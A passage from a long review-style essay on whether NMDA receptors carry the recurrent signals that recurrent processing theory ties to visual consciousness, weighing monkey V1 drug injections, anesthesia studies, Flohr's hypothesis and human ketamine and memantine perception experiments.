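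This could support the original idea, since Delay cells probably keep firing because they excite one another in loops, which would again link NMDA receptors with recurrence and AMPA receptors with input from outside. The Cue cells fit this reading less well. These prefrontal neurons respond only while the cue is visible, somewhat like V1 neurons, but low doses of either CNQX or the NR2B blocker reduced their firing. A prefrontal neuron's response to a visible stimulus can therefore depend on NR2B receptors. However, only five Cue cells were tested with CNQX and four with the NR2B blocker, and the signal may already have passed through several loops before reaching the frontal cortex.

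The areas may also differ more in the type of NMDA receptors at their synapses than in the number. Yang and colleagues note that in rodents, the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors is similar in V1 and the medial prefrontal cortex, but V1 has less of the NR2B subunit. A modeler who gave every synapse the right ratio but ignored the subunits would miss this difference.

The difference between V1 and prefrontal cortex limits where the drugs can help test RPT. In V1, a moderate dose of an NMDA blocker can weaken recurrent signals while sparing most of the visual response. In prefrontal cortex, a similar dose silences much of the ordinary firing, so it cannot isolate the long loops of Lamme's stage 4 from everything else those neurons do. If an NMDA blocker disturbed reports of seeing, it might have acted on the loops in visual cortex or on the frontal neurons that hold the answer in memory.

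### Local drugs and what the animal sees

Roelfsema and colleagues presented their result as a way to disrupt recurrent processing selectively, so that later experiments could test what it contributes to perception. Ifenprodil seems the most suitable of the three drugs because it weakened the modulation without weakening the visual response. If an animal given ifenprodil failed to detect the figure, a loss of signal from the eyes would be a very unlikely cause.

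Local drugs are poorly suited to the final step because they affect so little tissue. Yang and colleagues thought their doses were too small to change behavior, but Herrero and colleagues were surprised to find that theirs did. APV in V1 slowed monkeys' responses to a change at the location represented by the treated neurons, but only when the monkeys were attending to that location. CNQX slowed responses mainly when they were attending elsewhere. A slower response to a brightening bar does not show that the monkey failed to see the bar, and it could reflect the noisier signals that APV produced.

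Kirchberger and colleagues came closer to testing perception by silencing the late response of V1 altogether in mice, but silencing neurons with light does not reveal which receptors they were using. Linking the receptor identified in monkeys to the time window that matters for behavior in mice therefore requires an inference across species. The missing experiment would block NMDA receptors over a large enough part of V1 to cover the whole figure, leave the frontal cortex untouched, and have the animal report whether it saw anything. General anesthesia also suppresses figure-ground modulation, but it cannot replace this experiment because an unconscious animal cannot report what it saw.

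In the experiments on attention, the drugs usually took effect within half a minute to two minutes. The cortex therefore needs working NMDA receptors while it is processing the image, as well as the synapses they shaped during earlier learning. An emulation would have to reproduce whatever the receptors contribute from moment to moment, in addition to the weights of the brain's synapses.

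## Does anesthesia silence feedback by blocking NMDA receptors?

Fourteen years before Roelfsema and colleagues weakened figure-ground modulation with a drug, Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse had done so with a general anesthetic. In *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (1998), they used electrodes implanted in V1 to record the combined firing of small groups of neurons while awake monkeys kept their eyes still and viewed textured displays. The figure differed from its background in either the tilt of its lines or the direction of their motion. They then repeated the recordings with the monkeys under anesthesia.

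In the awake animals, the extra firing for figures developed over space and time much as the perceived figure does. Anesthesia suppressed this extra firing but left the neurons' ordinary tuning unchanged, so the drug had not shut V1 down. The researchers concluded that the tuning and the extra firing have separate mechanisms, and that the extra firing depends on the animal being awake.

The drug was isoflurane, according to *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches*, a later study of monkey visual cortex. Isoflurane is an inhaled anesthetic that acts mainly on the GABA-A receptor. GABA is the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and this receptor is a channel that lets negatively charged chloride ions into the cell, which makes the cell harder to excite. Isoflurane increases this flow of ions. It also weakly inhibits NMDA receptors and affects several other channels.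 The 1998 experiment alone therefore gives no reason to think anesthesia suppressed the modulation by blocking NMDA receptors. That idea came from a separate theory of how anesthetics work.

### Flohr's hypothesis

Hans Flohr, a brain researcher at the University of Bremen, proposed in the 1990s that all general anesthetics remove consciousness through the same final step. His paper *The NMDA receptor and general anaesthetic action* argues that consciousness depends on higher-order mental representations, which exist in the brain as large assemblies of neurons. In his account, NMDA receptors enable neurons to join into these assemblies, and every general anesthetic ultimately inhibits that process. Flohr's *An information-processing theory of anesthesia* (1995) adds that receptor activation determines how fast assemblies form. According to Flohr, consciousness disappears if, and only if,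 the brain's representational activity falls below a critical threshold.

The higher-order representations in this theory are self-referential, meaning roughly that the brain represents its own current state. RPT requires nothing of the kind. Lamme could nevertheless adopt the claim about the receptor without the claim about representations. Lamme had cited Flohr's work when he raised the question of NMDA receptors in 2006, and in 2010 he joined Flohr's hypothesis to the anesthesia result. The combined claim has three parts:

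1. General anesthesia removes figure-ground modulation.
2. Figure-ground modulation needs working NMDA receptors.
3. General anesthesia works by making NMDA-dependent processing fail.

Claim 3 does not follow from claims 1 and 2, because two treatments can abolish the same signal in different ways. For example, V1 also needs oxygen to produce figure-ground modulation, but this does not imply that anesthetics work by depriving V1 of oxygen. If all three claims are true, though, the failure of one receptor would explain why recurrent signals and consciousness disappear together.

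The local injections in monkey V1 support claim 2 well, but they don't show whether the receptors receive the feedback or amplify it afterwards. The other two claims need evidence from anesthesia itself.

### Does anesthesia remove the modulation?

The 1998 result concerns one drug and one kind of display. In several other recordings from anesthetized animals, stimuli outside a V1 neuron's receptive field still affected its response. Nothdurft, Gallant and Van Essen studied 146 V1 cells in anesthetized macaques and found that surrounding a line with a texture of other lines changed the response to it. In anesthetized mice, a textured figure evoked more activity in V1 than its background did, but not in the deep layers, where the effect is strong in awake monkeys.

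Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, used a different method. An image flashed to one eye makes a person stop seeing the image already shown to the other. Activity in macaque V1 changed slightly during this suppression, and the relative size of the change did not differ significantly between awake and anesthetized animals. The researchers suggest that the effect arises in V1, at an earlier stage or in nearby visual areas, without feedback from higher cognitive stages. However, they anesthetized the animals with a low concentration of isoflurane (0.3 percent) and fentanyl, an opioid painkiller. This mixture may have spared some feedback that a full dose of isoflurane would have suppressed.

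These results are consistent with the 1998 experiment, because signals from outside the receptive field can reach a neuron by several routes. Nearby lines can affect the neuron through horizontal connections or by changing the input before it reaches V1. Extra firing in the middle of a large figure, far from any border, is more likely to need feedback from higher areas. The simplest explanation is that anesthesia removes much of the long-range effect but spares some of the short-range effects.

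This reading is a small problem for RPT, because if horizontal interactions continue in an unconscious monkey, some kind of recurrent processing can occur without consciousness. Lamme could reply that these interactions are too weak or too local to organize a scene, but he would then need to specify how much recurrence is enough.

The comparison with fentanyl is more favorable to claim 1. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* reports weak figure-ground modulation in V4, a higher visual area, in monkeys given fentanyl. The modulation began 79 milliseconds after the image appeared and continued while the image was present. Fentanyl relieves pain without removing consciousness, so the researchers suggest that the choice of drug may explain why they found modulation when the 1998 experiment did not. They also mention the difference in area, since isoflurane might have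 suppressed feedback from V4 to V1. Because the two studies differ in both drug and area, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

### What anesthetics act on

General anesthetics vary widely in chemistry and in the receptors they affect. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* (2025) contrasts drugs that strengthen GABA-A inhibition with drugs that block NMDA receptors. The GABA-A group includes isoflurane, sevoflurane, propofol, etomidate, benzodiazepines and barbiturates. The NMDA group includes ketamine, xenon and nitrous oxide (laughing gas).

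| Anesthetic | Main actions | Direct block of NMDA receptors |
|---|---|---|
| Isoflurane, sevoflurane | Strengthen GABA-A inhibition; can also reduce glutamate release | Weak |
| Propofol | Strengthens GABA-A inhibition | Little |
| Ketamine | Blocks NMDA receptors; raises acetylcholine in the cortex | Strong |
| Xenon | Blocks NMDA receptors; increases current through certain potassium channels | Strong |
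| Nitrous oxide | Blocks NMDA receptors | Strong |

The division is approximate. *A Double-Edged Sword*, a review of anesthetic effects on the newborn brain, attributes the effects of volatile anesthetics mainly to GABA-A receptors but lists NMDA, acetylcholine, glycine and serotonin receptors as other possible targets.

Two biophysicists, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb, objected to Flohr's hypothesis because many drugs that reliably make people unconscious have little direct effect on NMDA receptors at the concentrations anesthetists use. If propofol can make someone unconscious while barely affecting the receptor itself, blocking the receptor cannot be how all anesthetics work.

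Flohr replies that drugs with other primary targets can act on the NMDA synapse indirectly, which is physiologically reasonable. Propofol strengthens inhibition and so makes cells harder to depolarize. More NMDA channels would then stay blocked by magnesium, even though propofol never binds to them. Isoflurane could do the same, and it also reduces glutamate release, so less transmitter would reach the receptors.

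But almost any drug that quiets the cortex would reduce NMDA current in this way, along with the current through every other channel that needs depolarization or glutamate. Calling the NMDA failure the "final common pathway" means that this failure, rather than one of the others, removes consciousness. To show this, researchers would have to find that restoring NMDA current during anesthesia brings back the lost function and that restoring other kinds of excitation does not.

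An experiment came fairly close to this test in the part of the rat thalamus that relays touch signals from the whiskers to the cortex. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) describes how high concentrations of isoflurane reduced the sustained response to whisker movement to a brief response when the movement began. Locally applying a drug that activates NMDA receptors restored the sustained response in most neurons, but so did drugs that activate AMPA receptors and drugs that block GABA-A receptors.

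This suggests that the neurons needed more excitation or less inhibition, whatever the receptor. Flohr could answer that AMPA current depolarizes the cell, which allows current through its NMDA channels. Adding an NMDA blocker to the AMPA-activating drug would test this answer. If the response still recovered, the recovery would not require NMDA current. Either way, the result concerns a relay in the thalamus and is not direct evidence about consciousness.

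The thalamus experiment also makes the 1998 result slightly harder to interpret. Isoflurane removed the later part of a response on its way to the cortex, before feedback within V1 could matter. If something similar happens to visual input, a V1 neuron under isoflurane might keep its tuning but receive too little sustained input for feedback to amplify. Figure-ground modulation would then disappear partly because the feedforward signal was too brief.

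### Feedback and feedforward signals under anesthesia

Anesthesia could selectively silence feedback without acting through NMDA receptors. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* (2018) notes that anesthetics cause unconsciousness at lower doses than are needed to block feedforward transmission to sensory cortex, and associates unconsciousness with a selective loss of modulatory feedback. The review cites the 1998 experiment as part of the evidence for this loss, so it is not fully independent support.

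In people, the evidence comes mostly from directed connectivity, a statistical estimate of how well past activity in one brain region predicts later activity in another. EEG studies with propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine have found a weaker influence of frontal on parietal regions during anesthesia, with less change in the opposite direction. This fits a selective loss of feedback, but the estimate can change because the signals change, even if the connections do not. The frontal and parietal regions also belong to the long loops of Lamme's stage 4, so the result is only indirect evidence about the local loops in visual cortex.

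*Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* mentions that isoflurane affects bottom-up and top-down connections in the rodent auditory cortex differently. Sikkens, Bosman and Olcese (2019) reviewed the wider animal literature in *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States* and concluded that unconscious states generally weaken feedback, but with clear exceptions. For instance, recordings of individual cells in rats showed that deep (non-REM) sleep preserves or even strengthens some long-range connections, although EEG had suggested a general decline.

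Their main exception is the brain's response to an unexpected stimulus, such as an odd tone in a regular series. This mismatch response combines adaptation to the repeated tone, which researchers usually regard as a feedforward effect, with detection of the departure from the pattern, which they usually attribute to feedback. Mismatch responses persist in unconscious states, so if detecting the departure does depend on feedback, some feedback can operate without consciousness. Alternatively, as Sikkens and colleagues point out, animals in supposedly unconscious states may sometimes be more conscious than researchers assume.

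Anesthetics affect more than feedback. *Subtype-specific modulation of inhibitory interneurons by general anesthetics* (2026) imaged calcium signals in the touch-sensitive cortex of mice, covering more than 600 excitatory neurons for each of three drugs. Isoflurane, propofol and ketamine all suppressed activity. Anesthetics may weaken feedback more than feedforward transmission, but the difference is one of degree.

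### Decoupling within pyramidal cells

Suzuki and Larkum found a mechanism in 2020 that might explain why anesthesia weakens feedback more than feedforward signals. It depends on the shape of the large pyramidal cells of layer 5, which each have a long apical dendrite that rises from the cell body to layer 1, at the surface of the cortex. Layer 1 receives mostly feedback, from higher cortical areas and the thalamus (Suzuki and Aru, 2025, *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*). Feedforward input tends to arrive near the cell body, where it can easily make the cell fire.

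Feedback has to travel much farther. A passive dendrite would lose most of the signal on the way, but apical dendrites can regenerate it. Strong input can set off NMDA spikes, which are brief self-sustaining events in the thin outer branches. Several together can open calcium channels near the dendrite's main fork and start a calcium spike, which makes the cell body fire a burst. Suzuki and Aru call the strength of this link between dendrite and cell body dendro-somatic coupling.

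Suzuki and Larkum tested whether anesthesia changes the coupling by shining light through a small optical probe to activate the far end of the apical dendrites in mice. They measured electrical activity at points along the dendrites. In awake mice, the activity traveled quickly to the cell bodies and made the cells fire. Under anesthesia, it faded on the way and evoked few or no spikes. Isoflurane, urethane and a combination of ketamine with the sedative xylazine all had this effect.

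The Einstein Center for Neurosciences Berlin's summary of *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* reports that blocking metabotropic glutamate receptors and acetylcholine receptors decoupled the dendrites, as anesthesia did. Inactivating the higher-order thalamus, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the cortex, had the same effect. Metabotropic receptors start chemical reactions inside the cell rather than acting as channels. Suzuki and Aru suggest that the resulting release of calcium from internal stores may maintain the coupling.

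This experiment is a problem for the view that anesthetics silence feedback at NMDA synapses. The light depolarized the dendrites directly, so the signal did not depend on glutamate released by feedback fibers, but it still failed farther along the dendrite. The experiment does not rule out that NMDA receptors helped the signal along, if enough glutamate was present. But it shows that feedback could fail under anesthesia even if every feedback synapse worked normally.

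Anesthetics can also affect the apical dendrite in other ways. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* describes four: suppressing calcium spikes, suppressing NMDA spikes, strengthening the inhibitory cells that act on the dendrite, and blocking a current that helps connect the dendrite to the cell body. Only the suppression of NMDA spikes would fit Flohr's hypothesis directly. *Effects of ketamine and propofol on muscarinic plateau potentials* (2025) reports that propofol inhibits both the channels that carry the connecting current and the L-type calcium channels that support calcium spikes. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2-Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* (2026) also implicates a potassium channel.

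If anesthetics do share a final pathway, decoupling is a better candidate than NMDA failure, since several molecular actions can cause it. Suzuki and Aru also describe a study of spontaneous activity in which layer 5 dendrites decoupled from their cell bodies just as animals lost consciousness, and recoupled when the animals regained it. Decoupling also occurred during sleep spindles, brief rhythms that dendrites followed but cell bodies did not.

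The link to figure-ground modulation is still an inference, because Suzuki and Larkum used light to imitate feedback and the mice were not looking at figures. The explanation also assumes that feedback acts mainly through apical dendrites, but in the mouse V1 experiments, part of the modulation came from reduced inhibition.

If metabotropic receptors only switch a cell between a coupled waking state and a decoupled anesthetized state, an emulation of a permanently awake brain could omit the receptors and keep its cells coupled. This shortcut would fail if coupling also varied during ordinary waking thought. The voltage dependence of an NMDA channel is harder to leave out, because the current through the channel changes with the cell's activity from moment to moment.

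### Experience under ketamine

Ketamine does not clearly support Flohr's argument, though it should be his best example because it blocks NMDA receptors directly and a large enough dose makes a person completely unresponsive. Unresponsive people are not always unconscious, and many patients who seemed fully anesthetized with ketamine have described vivid dreams afterwards.

*Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015) compared propofol, xenon and ketamine in 18 healthy volunteers, six per drug. Every volunteer reached the deepest level on a standard sedation scale, at which people don't respond to any stimulus. The researchers then activated a patch of frontal or parietal cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull and recorded the brain's reaction with EEG.

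They calculated the perturbational complexity index from each recording. They recorded which parts of the cortex responded significantly at each moment in a grid of ones and zeros, then measured how far the grid could be compressed. The grid compresses well if the response stays in one place or if the whole cortex responds in the same way. The index is therefore high only when the pulse affects many areas and those areas respond differently.

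| Drug | Mean index, awake | Mean index, unresponsive | Reports after waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 | No experiences |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 | No experiences recalled; one person had a vague sense of having felt something just before waking |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 | Long, vivid dreams in all six |

The lowest individual index under ketamine was 0.35, higher than the highest under propofol (0.30) or xenon (0.24). Under propofol the reaction stayed near the stimulated site and soon faded. Under xenon it spread across the cortex as one large, uniform wave. Under ketamine it moved among distant areas much as it does when people are awake.

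Resting EEG shows a similar pattern. In *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness*, Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues (2019) measured how steeply signal power falls as frequency rises. The fall became steeper in the unconscious states, but under ketamine it stayed, overall, close to that of wakefulness. Several researchers worked on both studies, so I would not count this as wholly separate confirmation. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* is slightly more cautious about ketamine and places it between wakefulness and the other two drugs.

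The comparison between xenon and ketamine is especially strong evidence against Flohr's theory. Both drugs block NMDA receptors, but people reported no experiences after xenon and long dreams after ketamine. Sarasso and colleagues attribute the difference to xenon's effect on potassium channels. These channels let positive charge out of neurons, which can push large parts of the cortex into the silent periods typical of deep sleep. Propofol could produce more localized silent periods through GABA-A receptors. On this account, whether experience disappears depends on what a drug does besides blocking NMDA receptors.

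People described their dreams only after waking, so one way to defend the hypothesis is to argue that they dreamed as the drug wore off or invented the memory. Sarasso and colleagues acknowledge that people can forget dreams or make them up. But all six people given ketamine reported dreams that seemed extended in time, none of the twelve given the other drugs did, and the index was high while the ketamine group was still unresponsive. A high index doesn't prove experience, but together with the reports it makes a late or invented dream less likely.

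A better defense is that ketamine leaves some NMDA receptors working. In Flohr's theory, consciousness requires representational activity above a threshold, and the remaining receptors may have kept it there. But this defense undermines one of Flohr's own arguments for the theory, which is that all drugs that directly inhibit NMDA receptors have anesthetic properties. If a person under ketamine is unresponsive but still conscious, ketamine's anesthetic properties do not show that blocking NMDA receptors removes consciousness.

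Ketamine also raises acetylcholine in the cortex, as Sarasso and colleagues note. This might compensate for the block, because acetylcholine is one of the transmitters that keep apical dendrites coupled to their cell bodies. Ketamine alone might therefore preserve in people the coupling that ketamine with xylazine removed in mice. If it doesn't, then vivid experience can occur with decoupled dendrites, and Suzuki and Aru's proposal has the same difficulty as Flohr's. The mouse experiment does not show which is true, because either drug could have caused the decoupling.

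How ketamine causes unresponsiveness is uncertain. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* gives the common explanation that the drug blocks NMDA receptors on inhibitory cells, so excitatory cells become overactive and the thalamus and cortex lose their normal coordination. But the mouse imaging study found that ketamine suppressed excitatory neurons. The effect may depend on dose, species or brain area, and *Effects of ketamine and propofol on muscarinic plateau potentials* states that the well-known receptor actions of ketamine and propofol do not fully explain how either drug alters consciousness.

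A defender of Lamme could also restrict the claim to seeing the outside world. The volunteers' dreams had nothing to do with their surroundings, so ketamine may have blocked conscious perception of stimuli without blocking experience itself. The EEG studies that found weaker frontal influence on parietal regions under ketamine fit this idea, since they suggest that this kind of feedback tracks responsiveness more closely than experience. However, the dreams were rich in visual content, and RPT implies that seeing something in a dream requires recurrent processing in visual areas, just as ordinary seeing does. If so, that processing continued despite enough NMDA blocker to make people unresponsive.

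This is evidence against the idea that a substantial block of NMDA receptors is enough to stop the processing on which visual experience depends. It does not show that recurrent processing can do without these receptors altogether, because some of them probably still worked. Flohr's broader hypothesis has more serious problems. The effects of ketamine suggest that people can stay conscious when their NMDA receptors are blocked, and for propofol and isoflurane the hypothesis relies on an indirect effect that nobody has separated from the drugs' other effects. RPT is less affected, because the 1998 finding that recurrent signals fade under anesthesia still supports it, whichever receptor is responsible.

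Recording figure-ground modulation in monkeys under ketamine alone, at an anesthetic dose, would help to separate these issues. If the modulation persisted, it would depend on fewer working NMDA receptors than the local injections in V1 suggest. If it disappeared at doses comparable to those at which people have vivid visual dreams, that would be a problem for Lamme, because the modulation would be a poor marker of visual experience in general.

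## Ketamine and memantine in studies of perception

Volunteers can take an NMDA blocker at a dose too low to make them unconscious and report what they see in pictures. The injections into monkey V1 gave no comparable evidence about perception. Meuwese and colleagues point out that the injections did not change how well the animals perceived the figures, and that nobody expected them to, partly because the figures were easy to see. A drug in the bloodstream reaches the whole visual cortex, but researchers then have to show that a change in perception is not just the result of sleepiness, confusion or poor attention.

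### Textures under ketamine

Meuwese and colleagues gave 20 volunteers ketamine in one session and saline in another, two weeks apart, and analyzed the results of 16. In the ketamine session, volunteers received a slow injection of 0.15 milligrams of S-ketamine (one of the drug's two mirror-image forms) per kilogram of body weight, then an infusion of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per hour. Testing began two hours after the injection.

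On each trial, a grid of short horizontal lines appeared. Three of the lines, away from the center, were diagonal and formed either a row or a column, and the volunteer had to say which. To keep their eyes on the center, volunteers also had to identify a letter there, a rotated T or L. A mask followed each grid, after 467 milliseconds at the start of the session and 66 at the end.

Ketamine made the volunteers worse at judging the texture (p = .002) and at identifying the letter (p = .004), but the loss on the texture was larger (p = .01 for the difference). The researchers attribute the extra loss to a failure to integrate features. Volunteers did about equally well on the texture whether or not they had identified the letter, so they were probably not sacrificing one task for the other. Their reaction times did not change. Ketamine made them sleepier, but sleepiness did not reliably correlate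 with performance (r = −.27, p = .31), though with 16 people this is weak evidence either way.

The effect of mask timing is harder to interpret. Ketamine impaired performance about as much when the mask came late as when it came early, which the researchers take as evidence that the drug did not simply make hard trials harder. But masks interrupt recurrent processing, so a drug that slowed this processing should have impaired performance most when the mask came early. Perhaps ketamine weakened the recurrent signals without slowing them. With so few volunteers, the test for a difference between early and late masks was also not very sensitive.

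Two-thirds of the volunteers reported side effects such as reduced visual acuity, dizziness and confusion. Blurred vision could have made the small diagonal lines hard to find without any change in recurrent processing. The researchers acknowledge this, and suggest that the blur might result from poor feature integration. The study was designed to be double-blind, but every volunteer knew in which session they had received ketamine.

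An earlier masking study, which Meuwese and colleagues discuss, found no effect of dextromethorphan, another NMDA blocker. In the same study, lorazepam impaired figure detection and reduced late brain activity while leaving early activity relatively intact. Lorazepam strengthens GABA-A inhibition, so a drug can apparently disrupt recurrent processing without first acting on NMDA receptors.

### Recognition and prediction

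Brain imaging can show where in the visual system ketamine has its effect. Van Loon and colleagues (2016), in *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Distorts Object Recognition by Reducing Feedback to Early Visual Cortex*, used Mooney images, which are photographs reduced to pure black and white. Most look like meaningless blotches until the viewer sees the original grayscale photograph and can then recognize the object in the Mooney image too. The Mooney image is the same before and after, so a changed response to it must come from what the viewer has learned.

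The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to compare patterns of activity across the visual cortex. After recognition, the pattern for a Mooney image was closer to the pattern for its grayscale version than to its own pattern before recognition. The patterns for different Mooney images also became less alike. Both changes occurred in early visual cortex and in part of the lateral occipital cortex, a higher area that responds to objects.

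Ketamine distorted these effects in early visual cortex only. If the drug had merely left people too confused to recognize the objects, the effects should have weakened in the higher area as well. Among the human studies, this is the closest match to the monkey injections, because it suggests that higher areas had the information but early visual cortex did not receive or use it normally. But fMRI measures changes in blood flow over seconds, so it cannot separate the feedforward sweep from the recurrent signals that follow it within a fraction of a second.

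There is little other evidence on whether ketamine spares the sweep in people. *Effects of Subanesthetic Ketamine Administration on Visual and Auditory Event-Related Potentials (ERP) in Humans*, a systematic review, found only three studies of the earliest EEG responses it considered, at around 100 milliseconds. One reported a larger visual response under ketamine, another found no change in the visual response, and the third reported a larger response to sounds. Neither visual study suggests that ketamine weakens early visual input, but two studies with differing results are weak evidence.

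In *Predictive Feedback, Early Sensory Representations, and Fast Responses to Predicted Stimuli*, Mohanta and colleagues studied feedback that occurs before an image appears. Volunteers heard a sound, waited, and then judged whether an image matched it. Some sounds predicted the image more reliably than others, and people responded faster after the reliable ones. During the wait, EEG showed signals passing from frontal to posterior areas and activity specific to the expected image.

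Low-dose ketamine disrupted both the faster responses and the activity that preceded the image. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Perception study may explain promising depression therapy*, reactions to all the images slowed to about the speed seen with the least predictive sounds. Dexmedetomidine, a sedative that does not act mainly on NMDA receptors, had neither effect, though it made people drowsier. On a scale from 1 (unresponsive) to 5 (awake), volunteers averaged 3.33 under dexmedetomidine and 4.85 under ketamine. This comparison is stronger evidence than a statistical correction would be that sedation alone does not explain ketamine's effects.

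Accuracy was 77.8 percent under ketamine, 81.0 percent under dexmedetomidine and 85.7 percent without ketamine. Reviewers asked whether these differences were significant and whether ketamine had changed the brain's resting rhythms. Such a change could alter the EEG measures even if ketamine had no specific effect on prediction. The reviewers also criticized the number of separate analyses.

Even if the result is sound, it may have little to do with the local loops of Lamme's stage 3. The predictions came from the frontal lobe, where many neurons lose much of their normal firing when NMDA receptors are blocked. Ketamine may have stopped frontal areas from forming the prediction, leaving nothing to send back. *Selective Prefrontal Disinhibition in a Roving Auditory Oddball Paradigm*, a modeling study of a different task, supports this possibility. It linked ketamine's effect on the brain's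 response to unexpected sounds to a change in inhibition within frontal circuits.

### More accurate perception under ketamine

A drug can make people worse at a task in many ways, so impaired performance is hard to interpret. Two studies avoided this problem by using tasks in which weaker use of context should make perception more accurate.

Schielke and Krekelberg (2021), in *N-methyl d-aspartate receptor hypofunction reduces visual contextual integration*, used the Chubb illusion, in which a striped patch looks fainter when a high-contrast pattern surrounds it. Neurons in V1 respond less to a patch with such a surround, which the researchers attribute to connections within V1 and feedback from higher areas. They predicted that ketamine would weaken the illusion.

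Two macaques learned to look toward whichever of two patches had the higher contrast. On the critical trials both patches had the same contrast, but only one had a surround. An animal without the illusion would choose each patch half the time. After an injection of salt water, the monkeys chose the surrounded patch on 25.0 percent of trials, much as people do. After 0.3 milligrams of ketamine per kilogram, injected into a muscle, they chose it on 31.6 percent (p = .002). The predicted increase appeared in each monkey separately, at 8.2 and 5.2 percentage points.

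Careless guessing would also have moved the choices toward 50 percent. To raise 25.0 percent to 31.6, the monkeys would have had to guess on about a quarter of the trials, which would have reduced their accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points on easy trials, where one patch clearly had more contrast. Accuracy on those trials fell by only 1.1 points, which was not significant. The monkeys also looked slightly farther from the central dot under ketamine, but the drug's effect remained after the researchers allowed for this.

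Weilnhammer, Rothkirch and colleagues (2025), in *N-methyl-d-aspartate receptor hypofunction causes recurrent and transient failures of perceptual inference*, found a similar change in people. In a double-blind experiment, 28 healthy volunteers received S-ketamine at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per hour in one session and saline in another. They watched moving dots that looked like a rotating sphere. When nothing showed which dots were in front, the direction of rotation was ambiguous and appeared to reverse spontaneously about every 14 seconds. In other blocks, the researchers added depth information to some or all of the dots and randomly reversed the direction it indicated.

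The volunteers' reports depended on the depth information and on what they had just seen. The researchers modeled the probability of seeing one direction at time *t* as a function of the sum

β_S × s_t + β_P × y_(t−1) + β_B

where s_t is the direction and strength of the depth signal, y_(t−1) is the direction the person saw 1.5 seconds earlier, and β_B is a constant bias. A large β_S means that people follow the screen. A large β_P means that they tend to keep seeing what they saw before. Ketamine increased the influence of the depth signal (by 0.45, against an average weight of 3.01; p < .001), so people followed the screen more accurately.

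A more detailed model, in which the weights could switch between two sets, fitted the reports much better. About every three minutes, people switched between a sensory-driven mode, in which the depth signal dominated, and a mode in which their previous perception dominated. Ketamine made people spend more time in the sensory-driven mode (p < .001) but did not change the weights within either mode. Patients with paranoid schizophrenia, which many researchers link to weak NMDA function, also spent more time in the sensory-driven mode than healthy people.

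Drowsiness is an unlikely explanation, because the volunteers felt less awake under ketamine but performed better. A change in how readily they reported reversals is harder to rule out, since button presses were the only evidence of what they saw. But the model predicted their confidence ratings, which the researchers had not used to fit it, and this somewhat supports the view that perception itself changed.

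Weilnhammer and colleagues describe the influence of the previous percept as an internal prediction. This influence could travel through feedback from higher areas, but it could also arise without such feedback if the neurons that represented the previous direction stay more active, or if their synapses stay temporarily stronger. The study therefore shows that an NMDA blocker changes how much the recent past affects perception, but it doesn't identify the connections responsible.

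The sphere is also a fairly demanding test of feature integration, because the display contains only dots. Volunteers under ketamine could still tell which way the sphere was turning, and did so more accurately. If RPT is right, combining the dots into an object should require recurrent processing, so enough of it must have survived the drug for volunteers to see the sphere.

The shift toward the senses seems to conflict with another account of ketamine. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* describes doses below the anesthetic range as producing bizarre, incoherent imagery that originates inside the brain. A difference in dose could explain the conflict. An explanation that Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest for psychosis may also apply. Time in the sensory-driven mode could distort people's model of the world, and that model would then shape what they perceive once expectations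 dominate again.

### Memantine and the Kanizsa triangle

None of the human ketamine studies above measured feedforward, horizontal and feedback signals in the same people. Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing during perceptual integration*, tried to do this with memantine, a milder drug prescribed for Alzheimer's disease. Like ketamine, memantine enters and plugs the NMDA channel, but it binds more weakly and has few side effects. A single 20-milligram dose made volunteers somewhat less calm in the first experiment (p = .005) and had no measurable effect on how they felt in the second.

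The stimulus was based on the Kanizsa triangle, in which three black discs, each with a wedge missing, make people see a triangle whose edges are not on the screen. The researchers could turn three features on and off independently:

- Rotating the discs removed the illusory triangle, the marker of feedback.
- Rotating three other elements put their lines out of alignment, or collinearity, the marker of horizontal processing.
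- Turning the whole figure upside down moved the darker part to the other half of the screen. This changed local contrast, the marker of feedforward processing.

The researchers trained a classifier for each feature on EEG recordings from a separate task. They then tested the classifiers on recordings made four hours after the volunteers had taken memantine or a placebo, when blood levels of memantine peak. They scored this procedure, called decoding, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They predicted that memantine would make the illusion harder to decode, might do the same for collinearity, and would not affect contrast.

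In the first experiment, 29 men watched a rapid stream of red figures containing two black targets, then said whether each target had contained the illusory triangle. Sometimes a mask hid the second target. Sometimes the second target came only 200 or 300 milliseconds after the first, when people often miss it because the first still occupies their attention. This lapse is called the attentional blink. Each man did the task once on memantine and once on the placebo, and neither he nor the experimenters knew which he had taken.

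Masking provided a check on the markers. It reduced the decoding score by 0.123 for the illusion, 0.026 for collinearity and 0.012 for contrast, roughly as expected if masks mainly interrupt recurrent processing.

The second experiment used a new group of 27 men and showed the figures one at a time. In separate blocks, the men judged the illusion, the collinearity or the contrast, so each feature was relevant to the task in some blocks. The table gives memantine's effect on decoding. A Bayes factor of 102 means that the data are 102 times as likely if the drug has an effect as if it has none, while a factor of 0.23 means that they are about four times as likely if it has none.

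| Feature | Experiment 1, first target | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | No significant effect (p = .56, Bayes factor 0.23) | No significant effect |
| Collinearity | No significant effect (p = .31, Bayes factor 0.32) | Weak improvement overall |
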